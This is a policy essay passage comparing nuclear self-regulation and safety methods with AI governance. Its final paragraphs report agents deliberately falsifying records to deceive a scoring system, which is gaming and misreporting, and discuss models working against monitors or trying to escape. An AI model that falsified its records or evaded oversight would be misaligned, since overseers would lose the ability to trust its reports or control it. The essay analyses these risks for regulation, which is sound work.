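The nuclear industry also inspects itself. Nine months after Three Mile Island, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which circulates lessons from incidents. About every two years, it sends a team to each plant to grade how well the plant is run. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, and experienced operators can spot bad habits that don't break any rules. The grades are confidential, but chief executives see them and the industry's insurer considers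 them when it sets premiums.

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj recommends that AI companies learn from the nuclear industry's self-regulation. One reckless company can push the others to follow it, and an accident at one could damage them all. The AI industry's closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, which four large developers founded in 2023 to share research and information, not to inspect one another.

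INPO had advantages that an AI version would lack. Most of its founders were regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing another company's engineers around their plants. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. American law also makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation after a large accident at any reactor, which gives each owner a financial interest in the others' safety. Legislators could create a similar interest in AI through liability and insurance. American law caps reactor owners' liability, and Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a cap in return for certified safety practices. They acknowledge that a cap on compensation does not limit the harm.

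Peer review can also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin metal lining to hold back the cooling water. The leak had continued for years despite visits from INPO and the NRC. INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant, and an AI institute without such a regulator would have much less influence over a company that ignored its advice.

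### Where the comparison breaks down

Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful even where it fails, because it helps to know that a policy will not transfer to AI. The differences between the two technologies weaken some nuclear methods more than others.

AI changes much faster than reactors. A review every ten years would come too late for a model that its developer replaces within months, and a safety case may be out of date before a regulator finishes reviewing it. Reviews should therefore happen when a system changes, such as when it gains new abilities or wider access, rather than at fixed intervals. Speed is also an advantage, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a safeguard for every user in a day, whereas strengthening a reactor can take a decade, as it did with France's emergency generators.

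That advantage disappears if someone publishes or steals the model's weights. Hatz describes proposals to control advanced chips much as governments control uranium. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. The release of a trained model also has no nuclear parallel. If a model's weights will be public, regulators have to do most of the licensing before release. Protection afterwards depends on other defences, such as secure computers and quick vaccine production.

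There is also no agreed theory of how AI systems fail. Reactor engineers know that they must protect the cooling and the containment in any accident. A general-purpose model could contribute to harm through computer networks, laboratories, financial markets or persuasion, and nobody has a complete list. Designers can still restrict a few resources and abilities that many accidents would require. An agent without internet access, money or the ability to copy itself has fewer ways to do damage, whatever the reason for its behaviour.

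The most serious difference is that an AI system, unlike a flood, may work against its safeguards or alter the measurements used to monitor it. METR found that about 7 per cent of the records it analysed contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples it found were small tests, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scoring system, not people. But an inspector who relies on a system's own records needs to know that the system could not have changed them.

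Nuclear regulators have experience with intelligent opponents from guarding plants against attack. They specify what kind of attacker a plant must resist, without estimating how likely an attack is. Since 2005, American law has required mock attacks on each plant at least every three years. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer to assume that its model is trying to escape, and have independent testers play the model's part. The method is limited, however, because although human guards can imitate human attackers well, testers may not be able to imitate a system more capable than themselves.
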